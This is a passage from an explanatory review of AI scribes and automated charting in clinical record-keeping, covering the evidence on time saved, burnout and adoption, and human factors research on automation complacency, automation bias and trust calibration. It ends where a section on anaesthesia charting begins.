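# Automating clinical record-keeping and monitoring: effects on clinicians' attention, trust and skill

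## What record-keeping work is being taken over from clinicians?

Clinical record-keeping means recording what a patient reports, what examinations and measurements find, and what doctors and nurses decide and do. In richer countries, most of this information goes into an electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and charts. The next clinician on duty relies on that record, insurers base payments on it, and courts consult it when care has gone wrong. Clinical monitoring is the related task of following a patient's condition over hours or days, by observing the patient and reading instruments, so that staff notice a deterioration in time to act.

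Machines have done parts of record-keeping and monitoring for decades. Bedside monitors count heartbeats, and laboratory systems send results to the record without anyone retyping them. But a person had to write the narrative part of the record until the early 2020s, when large language models began to draft it. These are programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. Hospitals now use them to draft visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. The clinician reads and approves each draft before it enters the record or goes to the patient.

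Automation raises concerns about its effects on clinicians as well as about the quality of the drafts. Writing a note makes a doctor think about the patient, and taking a pulse by hand brings a nurse to the bedside. When machines do these tasks, clinicians may observe and check less, rely on the machine more than its reliability justifies, or lose old skills. They may also use the freed attention for the patient. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have debated this kind of trade-off in cockpits and control rooms since the 1980s. The clinical evidence is newer and much of it is indirect, and a finding about diagnosis need not hold for documentation or monitoring.

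### The steps of the work

Suppose a man comes to a clinic short of breath. The doctor or nurse first observes him, and may notice that he stops for air mid-sentence. Then someone, usually a nurse or a medical assistant, measures his pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. Next, the readings have to be transcribed from the device to the chart, and the spoken words into text. Nurses used to copy readings onto paper and later typed them into the EHR. Many doctors dictated their notes, and transcriptionists typed up the recordings.

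Summarising means turning twenty minutes of talk into half a page with a history, findings, an assessment and a plan, and leaving out most of what was said. Doctors did this themselves or, in some American clinics and emergency departments, corrected a note written by a human scribe who sat in on the visit. The next task is coding, in which doctors and professional coders translate diagnoses and services into standard codes for billing and statistics. Finally, a clerk or medical secretary traditionally files the result and sends copies where they need to go.

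Human scribes are the closest predecessor of today's software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a literature review, cites a scribe programme at two academic emergency departments where documentation time fell by 36%. Cost and staff shortages kept such programmes small.

Machines now do part of every step except the first. Measuring was automated long ago, and transcribing and filing more gradually. Summarising has been automated only recently, and coding is following.

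### From microphone to signed note

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review and sign. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* distinguishes scribes, which capture and interpret a conversation, from dictation software, which turns a clinician's deliberate speech into text. A clinician who dictates still has to compose the note.

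Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, followed a pilot in English general practices and hospital clinics and watched 16 hours of consultations. The clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent and switched on the recording, on a desktop computer or a phone. From there the process has several stages:

1. Audio software detects speech and separates the voices, so that the system can attribute each remark to the patient, the clinician or a relative.
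2. Speech recognition converts the audio to a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a structured note, usually by filling in a template with headings for the history, the findings and the plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it off.
5. The note goes into the EHR. An integrated scribe fills in the fields directly. With a stand-alone scribe, the clinician copies and pastes.

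AI scribes differ in their features. The hospital group Quirónsalud built its own scribe for Spanish outpatient clinics, which automatically identifies the language of the visit (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*). Clinicians using a Swedish system can revise a draft by typing, dictating, or telling the software what to change (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*).

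This kind of scribe works only from sound. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen without speaking, the transcript won't record the examination. Clinicians in the English pilot had to change how they spoke so that the software would capture their reasoning. In the third stage, the model also selects what matters, which a typist never did. It can drop a symptom, attribute a remark to the wrong person or add something nobody said. The clinician's review is the main protection against these errors.

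Tools that draft replies to patients use the same kind of model but don't record speech. In one American system reviewed in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the patient's message, selected data from the record and the last clinic note, and drafts a reply for the clinician to edit.

### Automated charting

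Automated charting copies readings from monitors and other devices into the record without a person writing them down. It is older and simpler than AI scribes and needs no language model. A blood pressure cuff inflates on a timer, a finger clip reads oxygen saturation, and the monitor sends the values over the hospital network. Interface software matches the device to a patient by bed number or wristband scan, converts the values to a format the EHR accepts, and enters them in the flowsheet, the grid of times and numbers that nurses call the chart.

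On many wards, a nurse confirms the monitor's readings before they enter the record. In operating theatres, anaesthesia systems commonly write them straight into the record, minute by minute. Either way, someone has to choose how often to store a reading, because a monitor produces far more than anyone wants to keep.

When monitors send readings directly to the chart, the typical faults differ from a scribe's. A loose sensor produces a false number that looks just like a true one in the chart, and a monitor still linked to the bed's previous patient sends accurate numbers to the wrong chart. A nurse who copies the number by hand has a chance of noticing that it doesn't fit the patient in the bed.

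### Four stages of automation

These tools are all called automation, but they do quite different things. The standard way to sort them comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different degree. The paper's ten-point scale for decisions and actions runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. Sign-off is level five, where the machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves. A charting system that files a reading and then lets the nurse delete it is closer to level seven.

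Applied to the clinic, the scheme gives roughly this:

| Tool | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated charting | Machine takes and sends readings | Staff | Staff | Machine files the value, on many wards after a nurse confirms it |
| Ambient AI scribe | Clinician asks and examines; machine records the talk | Machine selects and summarises | Clinician, though a draft may word the assessment and plan | Clinician signs; an integrated system files |
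| Drafted replies to patients | Machine collects the message and parts of the record | Machine | Machine proposes an answer; clinician accepts or changes it | Clinician sends |
| Suggested billing codes | Machine takes in the note | Machine | Machine proposes; clinician or coder chooses | Clinician or coder submits |
| Deterioration scores and alarms | Machine | Machine combines readings or compares them with a limit | Staff | Staff |
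| Diagnostic aids, such as marks on a scan | Machine processes the image | Machine | Clinician, sometimes with a proposed diagnosis | Clinician |

The scribe is hard to assign to one stage. Vendors and hospitals present it as clerical help, which suggests the first stage, but summarizing involves analysis. Once the draft contains an assessment and a plan, the software has written down a decision that the doctor may or may not have voiced. An experiment in which doctors receive wrong diagnostic advice therefore applies only partly to scribes, and hardly at all to automated charting.

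Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is a reason for caution about any tool in the table. The main argument for automating is still that it takes work away from clinicians.

### Time spent on records, and time saved

Clinicians spend much of the day on records. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, cite an American time-and-motion study in which physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on the EHR and desk work and 27% face to face with patients, with another hour or two on the record in the evening. Those two percentages match the often repeated claim of nearly two hours at the computer for every hour with a patient. NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, reports a lower figure from newer EHR log data, about one hour in the EHR per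 hour of scheduled care in primary care. Only part of this time goes to writing notes; clinicians also use the EHR to look up results, place orders and answer messages.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of scribes so far. It uses EHR logs from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between 2023 and 2025. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change among clinicians who got a scribe with the change over the same period among those who did not, which removes trends that affect everyone. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3) per eight hours of scheduled patient care. They also had about half a visit more per week. Work outside scheduled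 hours ("pajama time"), which scribes are meant to reduce, did not change significantly.

Adopters had been spending more than seven hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours, so 13 minutes is a cut of about 3%. For documentation alone, the cut is about 10%. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, at 21 minutes of EHR time and 27 minutes of documentation time. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a release from Mass General Brigham, one of the participating institutions, reports that only 32% of adopters used it that much. That figure is probably a little low, because use could not be measured for a quarter of adopters. Among the rest, the share is 43%.

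At four of the five centres, clinicians chose to have the scribe, which weakens the study's design regardless of its sample size. The method accounts for fixed differences between keen and reluctant clinicians, but it cannot rule out that the keen ones were reorganising their work in other ways at the same time.

Randomised trials avoid that problem and suggest savings of a similar size. HealthDay (2025) reported a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to usual care. Rotenstein and colleagues describe a single-site trial of the same design, in which one product cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference, so the choice of product may matter as much as whether to automate.

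Studies without a comparison group can overstate how much time a scribe saves. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, median EHR time per appointment fell by 2.0 minutes among clinicians with a scribe, but it also fell by 0.4 minutes among those without one. Savings also tend to be larger when clinicians estimate them from memory than when they are measured from logs. Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, asked 177 established Swedish users how long a note took before and after they started using a scribe, and the estimates fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72, or 29%. In the Spanish clinics, consultations took about as long with the scribe (15.0 minutes) as without it (14.7 minutes).

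### Workload and burnout

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, available up to 2025, of AI tools for notes, discharge summaries and messages. Pooling 14 of them gave a standardised mean difference of −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.93 to −0.49) for documentation workload and related burnout. This means the average clinician with the tool reported or recorded a burden about 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the ordinary spread between people), which is a moderate effect by the usual convention. The result deserves less weight than its narrow interval suggests, because the reviewers classed none of the 23 studies as a randomised trial, 11 only compared before with after, the median study had 40 participants, and results varied considerably between studies.

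The most quoted result on burnout comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025), in which the share of participating clinicians who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, and the novelty of a new tool might last about a month. An earlier review of six studies, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025), found no overall change in burnout in the two studies that used standard scales. It also found that notes got longer.

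Gong and colleagues applied stricter statistics to 21 studies of clinical AI. In three studies of ambient scribes, the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new hospital would probably fall, runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds of burnout there could fall by more than 90% or nearly quadruple. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for burnout and moderate for workload. On workload, clinicians with a scribe reported less time pressure and less effort, but the fall in mental demand was not statistically significant. All of this evidence comes from volunteers who took up the tools early.

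Saving thirteen minutes a day seems too little to reduce burnout as much as Olson and colleagues reported. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says in the Mass General Brigham release that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the reduction. Perhaps clinicians also benefit from not having to type and listen at once. If so, the scribe has changed how they work during the visit, which the minutes in an EHR log don't measure.

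### How far the tools have spread

Adoption figures depend heavily on whether one counts hospitals or visits. Nearly two thirds of American hospitals that use the Epic record system had adopted an ambient tool by 2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The Rollins School of Public Health, whose researchers did the study, puts the figure at 62% of 2,784 hospitals. A hospital counts as an adopter even if few of its doctors use the software. Vanderbilt University's health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on a single day in January 2025, and ten weeks later 20.1% of visit notes involved the scribe, according to the university's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). At Quirónsalud, the share of outpatient visits in which a scribe was used rose from 2.7% to about 31% over 16 months.

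Surveys of individual doctors give similar figures. Doximity, an online network for American physicians, found that 29% of those it surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools, up from 20% the previous spring. Its respondents were not a representative sample. For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in Britain in August 2025 and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to.

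The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians were using AI in 2026. That figure covers every professional use, including looking up research. Becker's Physician Leadership, a trade outlet, describes it as "awareness or use" in *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, and TechTarget reports 72% for use in the same survey. The breakdown by task is more informative about record-keeping: 30% of physicians use AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients.

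These counts mostly leave out nurses. Most scribe projects have been for physicians, as *Beyond human ears* points out, even though nurses do much of the charting. The main task machines have taken over from nurses is copying vital signs, which the adoption surveys do not cover.

### The record and its by-products

Almost all of these results concern the clerical work of producing a record. A machine can do this work, and the evidence so far suggests that it saves clinicians some time and probably some strain. But making a record by hand also helped clinicians notice things. To chart a breathing rate, a nurse had to watch the patient's chest. Writing the note at the end of a visit gave the clinician a chance to remember what the patient had said and notice if it did not fit the diagnosis. A doctor copying a drug dose might see that it was wrong.

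It is unclear how much these by-products were worth. Some hand-charting was mindless, and clinicians with a backlog of notes paste in old text without thinking. A doctor who no longer types may look at the patient more, so the automation might do no harm, or even help, but time savings can't show whether that is true. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six prominent evaluations of scribes in real clinics. Most measured efficiency and satisfaction, and none assessed clinicians' reasoning. Gong and colleagues similarly found that none of their 21 studies had used a validated instrument to measure whether clinicians were checking the machine's output less than they should.

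## Why do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

The evaluations of scribes barely cover checking, but psychologists and engineers have studied it for decades in other kinds of work. Their participants were mostly pilots, plant operators and students at flight simulators, who monitored instruments or acted on automated advice. Researchers can look for the same mechanisms in medicine, but they can't use these findings to estimate how often a doctor will miss an error in a draft, because nobody in the founding experiments reviewed a clinical note.

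### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. An engineer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, which are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

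Watching for a rare fault requires vigilance, which means staying attentive for a long time. Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm to detect faults. But somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be checking it.

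Industrial plants traditionally made operators keep a log so that they would stay attentive. Bainbridge dismissed this remedy because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." This is a reason to doubt that charting by hand keeps nurses attentive, though Bainbridge offered it as an observation and gave no data.

Checking is also difficult when a computer makes decisions faster, and from more variables, than a person can follow. The operator can't check each step, only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should base that judgement on. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft is better placed because they heard the conversation, at least while the memory is fresh.

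Taking over is harder still, because manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the plant behaves. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been standing by has no such picture and must act on very little information when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Researchers have since looked for deskilling, the loss of skill through lack of practice, in pilots and doctors.

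Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. Errors in text from a language model are similarly hard to notice, since an invented symptom reads as smoothly as a real one.

The paper is an argument illustrated with examples, some of which show people trusting machines too little. At one plant, operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless a manager was present. In a study Bainbridge cited, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well, so full checking can add more work than the machine saves.

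Psychologists still disagree about why attention fails. The older view is that monitors have too little to do and become drowsy. Grier et al. (2003) pointed to studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as both tedious and mentally demanding, which suggests that watching uses up effort. Young and Stanton proposed instead, in *Attention and automation*, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, leaving the operator of a quiet system less able to respond when trouble starts. If watching uses up effort, monitors need rest, but if a light workload shrinks their capacity, they need more to do. In either case, perfect vigilance is an unrealistic demand, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, calls it fundamentally impossible.

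### Steady machines and busy people

Bainbridge claimed that operators stop watching reliable automation, but the claim had little experimental support until Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges.

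Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) replicated the experiment, and their paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, describes details of the gauge task that matter for the dispute that followed. There were four gauges. When one drifted to an abnormal value, the automation usually reset it. When the automation failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct the fault by hand. After that, the gauge reset itself and the computer scored a miss without telling the participant.

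Reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation corrected. It stayed at 87.5% for some participants, stayed at 56.25% for others, and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting its failures substantially less often than those whose automation kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency. Automation complacency now means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks.

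The "busy" part of the definition comes from the study's second result. When participants only watched the gauges, with no steering or fuel to manage, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently read the gauges and knew what to do. This result also fits poorly with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although sessions lasted only 30 minutes and faults were far more frequent than in a well-run plant.

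People detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant, even when it missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Automation that poor gives little reason for trust, so consistency seems to matter as well as the level of reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, which tracked eye movements, points more strongly to the level of reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges least and detected the fewest failures.

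### An aid that is sometimes silent and sometimes wrong

The gauge routine could only fail by doing nothing, but the aid in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) could also tell people to do the wrong thing. The study examined automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong machine output.

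*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

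The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, silent on six, and wrong on six. The figures below are average numbers of events without an error. Those for the wrong directions are inferred from the report's scores for the other rows.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right direction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong direction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
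| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong direction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directions.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses than students without it. The published abstract reports that people without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The overall difference, if anything, understates the aid's benefit, because students without the aid could not follow a wrong direction from it and so got six events right by default. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the twelve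 it got wrong. If an error on one of those twelve did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on the others, these students would have been better off without the aid.

The students who had the aid kept the symbol on target no better than those without it, and they rated the work as just as difficult.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave the right direction 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Thinking the aid fallible evidently did not protect them from errors. Their attitudes were still somewhat related to how many errors they made. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it gave more bad directions made fewer.

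### The attention account

By 2010, complacency in monitoring and bias in following advice had separate research literatures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that both come largely from the way people distribute attention. Their account is roughly that a person with several tasks can't attend to all of them, and the task handled by a reliable machine is the obvious one to neglect. The person looks less often at the raw information behind the machine's output. Usually nothing bad happens, which makes the neglect seem justified, so the person looks even less often. Checking recovers for a time if a failure is discovered, but a failure that goes unnoticed has no such effect.

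People can also stop paying attention while still looking at a display. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed cases in which people looked at the display that contradicted the machine but didn't take in what it showed. Making someone open a screen or scroll through a page therefore doesn't guarantee that they check the information.

Experts as well as novices can stop checking machines that are usually right, and practice alone doesn't seem to cure the problem. Some of the best-known evidence comes from pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire in which an automated checklist advised shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with one quarter of those with a traditional checklist. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the more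 experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience may help in other settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 pathology experts doing a diagnostic task let wrong software advice overturn a correct first judgement in about 7% of cases, but that the more experienced ones depended on the software less.

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, but one experiment is more encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had 48 students fly a simulation alone and 96 fly it in pairs, all with an imperfect automated aid. Some were told they could verify the aid's directions, and others that they must. A third group was also taught about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Pairs did no better than individuals. Teaching students about these errors reduced errors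 of commission but had no effect on errors of omission.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a direction from the machine gives the person an occasion to remember the warning, while silence provides no such cue. Similarly, a clinician reading a draft note can see a false sentence and doubt it, but nothing on the page points to missing content.

Divided attention is probably only part of the explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists at Delft, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Divided attention explains the weak form well but explains little of the strong form, because the person has already looked at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera,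 which found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram with a computer's interpretation beside it. Checking the machine in these diagnostic tasks meant redoing much of the reasoning. Glancing at a gauge is much easier, which may be why people with nothing else to do checked so well in 1993.

### Trust that matches reliability

People who defer to a machine after looking at the evidence presumably trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard theory of such trust, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, time pressure and the effort of checking as well as on trust. A nurse may distrust a monitor and still rely on it because six other patients are waiting.

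Lee and See wanted trust to be appropriate, which depends mainly on calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust leads people to use a machine where it will fail, and distrust leads them to reject one that would help. Trust also varies in resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability, so someone who trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and occasions or to the system as a whole. A doctor might reasonably trust a scribe's account of the patient's story but distrust its spelling of drug names. If the doctor had only one overall level of trust, even one that was correct on average, they would check the story too much and the drug names too little.

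According to Lee and See, people base their trust in an automated system on what it has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers meant it for (purpose). They come to trust it partly by reasoning, partly by analogy or reputation, and to a large extent by feeling, so things unrelated to reliability, such as a polished interface, can affect their trust.

The theory also describes how distrust can sustain itself. People learn how good a machine is mainly by using it, so a person who rejects it early gets few chances to discover that it has improved. Overtrust can also sustain itself, because someone who doesn't check the machine doesn't find its errors. In the 1993 experiment, the computer never reported the failures it had missed. Much clinical work provides similarly little feedback, and a doctor who signs a note with a mistake in it may hear about it months later or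 not at all.

It is less certain how much overtrust contributes to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey gave it a leading role, saying that it induces both complacency and bias. However, the students Skitka studied followed an aid whose reliability they underestimated. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group found only a weak relationship between believing that computers are superior and making errors of commission. Skitka's group favoured the explanation that people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save mental effort. They thought trust mattered more when the contrary evidence was easy to see, and saving effort mattered more when people had to look for it.

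People can also trust automation too little. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had seen a program make a mistake then rejected its advice, even though it outperformed human judgement. Over-reliance is therefore a common risk of automation, but it is not inevitable.

### The trade-off at higher degrees of automation

The discussion so far has treated automation as either present or absent, but designers usually have to choose how much to automate. A system is more automated when it takes on later stages of a task, from gathering information through to acting, or does more of the work within a stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

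Higher degrees of automation improved performance as long as the automation worked, and tended to lower workload. When it failed, people with more automation did worse. They also had poorer situation awareness, which for a clinician means knowing the patient's current state, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, describes the risk that a person will be "out of the loop" when they need to step in.

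Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. If that holds in clinics, a scribe that summarises a conversation would be safer than one that proposes a treatment plan. However, none of the evidence comes from scribes, and a doctor reading a note after a visit is in a different situation from an operator whose plant is failing.

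Researchers also dispute how far the finding applies to complex workplaces. The engineer David Kaber questioned whether levels of automation predict performance well enough to guide design, and pointed to inconsistent results among individual experiments. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the studies in the meta-analysis were reasonably chosen, but doubted that such data can be used to deduce performance in complex systems. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from the parts, so they preferred to develop principles by observing complex settings directly. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns if some parts are simplified and others elaborated.

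A hospital is complex in this sense. A pharmacist, a nurse or the patient may catch a missed error in a note before it does harm, while a laboratory simulation with one student and one screen has no such later checks. It is safest to read the 18 experiments as a warning about the direction of the effect. A tool can make work easier on ordinary days but make bad days worse, and a study that measures only ordinary days will find only the benefit.

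### How much checking is enough?

Everything above assumes that people check reliable machines too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how operators divide their attention, challenged this assumption in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that complacency means checking less than one should, so nobody can diagnose it without first deciding how much one should check. The early experiments inferred complacency from the number of failures people missed, without setting such a standard.

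That inference is invalid, because even an ideal monitor misses things. Anyone watching several displays has to leave each one unwatched some of the time. In the gauge task, a failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half the failures, and one who glanced every ten seconds would catch nearly all. But extra glances at the gauges take time from steering and fuel, which participants were told were equally important. A detection score of half could therefore reflect either carelessness or the best available division of effort.

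The amount of checking that makes sense also depends on the machine. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm the check would then prevent, and *c* the cost of checking, including other work left undone. A check is worth making only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If the machine improves and *p* falls tenfold, many checks that used to be worthwhile no longer are. It is therefore sensible to check less as a machine proves reliable, even though this means occasionally missing a failure. The same rule can justify constantly checking a very reliable machine if *L* is large enough, as it might be for the dose of a dangerous drug.

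Moray called people who monitor a display complacent if they check it less often than is optimal, sceptical if they check it more often, and "eutectic" if they check it just often enough. In a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design.

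Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the optimal way to divide attention among the three tasks in the 1993 experiment. Their model rated the efficiency of each strategy, and they compared the optimum with the eye movements from their replication. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy, as would be expected if they were complacent, but their strategy became more efficient over time. If growing confidence in the machine were the cause of their poor detection, they should have moved away from the optimum, so Bagheri and Jamieson judged the pattern inconsistent with complacency. The optimum was also the same at every level of reliability, so the model doesn't support the idea that a better machine needed fewer glances in this experiment.

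Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) replied more directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Confirming each diagnosis required inspecting a known set of readings, which provided the missing standard. Participants inspected fewer readings than they needed to, and those who followed a false diagnosis had been among the least thorough. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that identifying complacency requires such a standard, and they recommended measuring what people look at instead of what they miss.

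This answers part of the objection by showing that people accepted diagnoses without taking the readings needed to confirm them. But taking all those readings may not be worthwhile when there is other work to do, and fully verifying a very reliable aid could itself be what Moray called sceptical monitoring. The experiment shows that people checked less than they needed to be certain. Whether they checked less than was sensible depends on how much other work checking would displace and how much harm a missed error would do, and the experimenters set neither.

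### Label or explanation?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more general criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), where they argued that complacency, like situation awareness, belongs to folk psychology. They wrote that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into measurable parts. Investigators see that a pilot failed to monitor an instrument, call this complacency, and then cite complacency as the reason for the failure. A concept used in this circular way cannot be refuted, and people easily apply it to situations it was never meant for.

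Aerossurance describes a British rail inquiry into accidents to track workers since 2005, which found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. In a 2015 near miss outside Doncaster, which involved no automated system, a team walked back along an open line after lunch because they had walked along it safely that morning. They all agreed that complacency had played a part, but the word adds nothing to that explanation.

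Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiological signs and what people report, and that each is distinct from the performance it helps to predict. For instance, a person can have good situation awareness and still perform badly. They also pointed to a large body of experiments and to computational models.

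*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes one such model of complacency, a simulated network of simple units that learns from experience. It reproduces the basic fall in detection, the protective effect of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the person. A model that fits known findings may still be wrong about the mechanism, but this one shows that the idea is more than a label, because it can be stated precisely enough to calculate with.

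The reply works better for the experiments than for the accident reports. Parasuraman and colleagues decided in advance who would have steady automation and who would have other tasks. Detection could have come out the same in every group, which would have counted against the complacency explanation, but it didn't. An investigator who starts from a missed signal and infers complacency hasn't tested the explanation in this way, and neither has a hospital reviewing a doctor who signed a wrong note. The error alone doesn't show whether the doctor checked too little. To judge that, the hospital would need a record of what the doctor compared with the draft, how often drafts of that kind are wrong, and what other work was waiting.

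## Do clinicians watch the patient less closely when the record fills itself in?

The oldest direct tests of this question come from anaesthesia. During an operation, the anaesthetist must watch an unconscious patient and chart blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and other readings every few minutes. Machines that fill in this chart went on sale in the 1980s, and researchers have since measured what anaesthetists notice with and without them. The studies covered automated charting, so they apply only loosely to ambient scribes.

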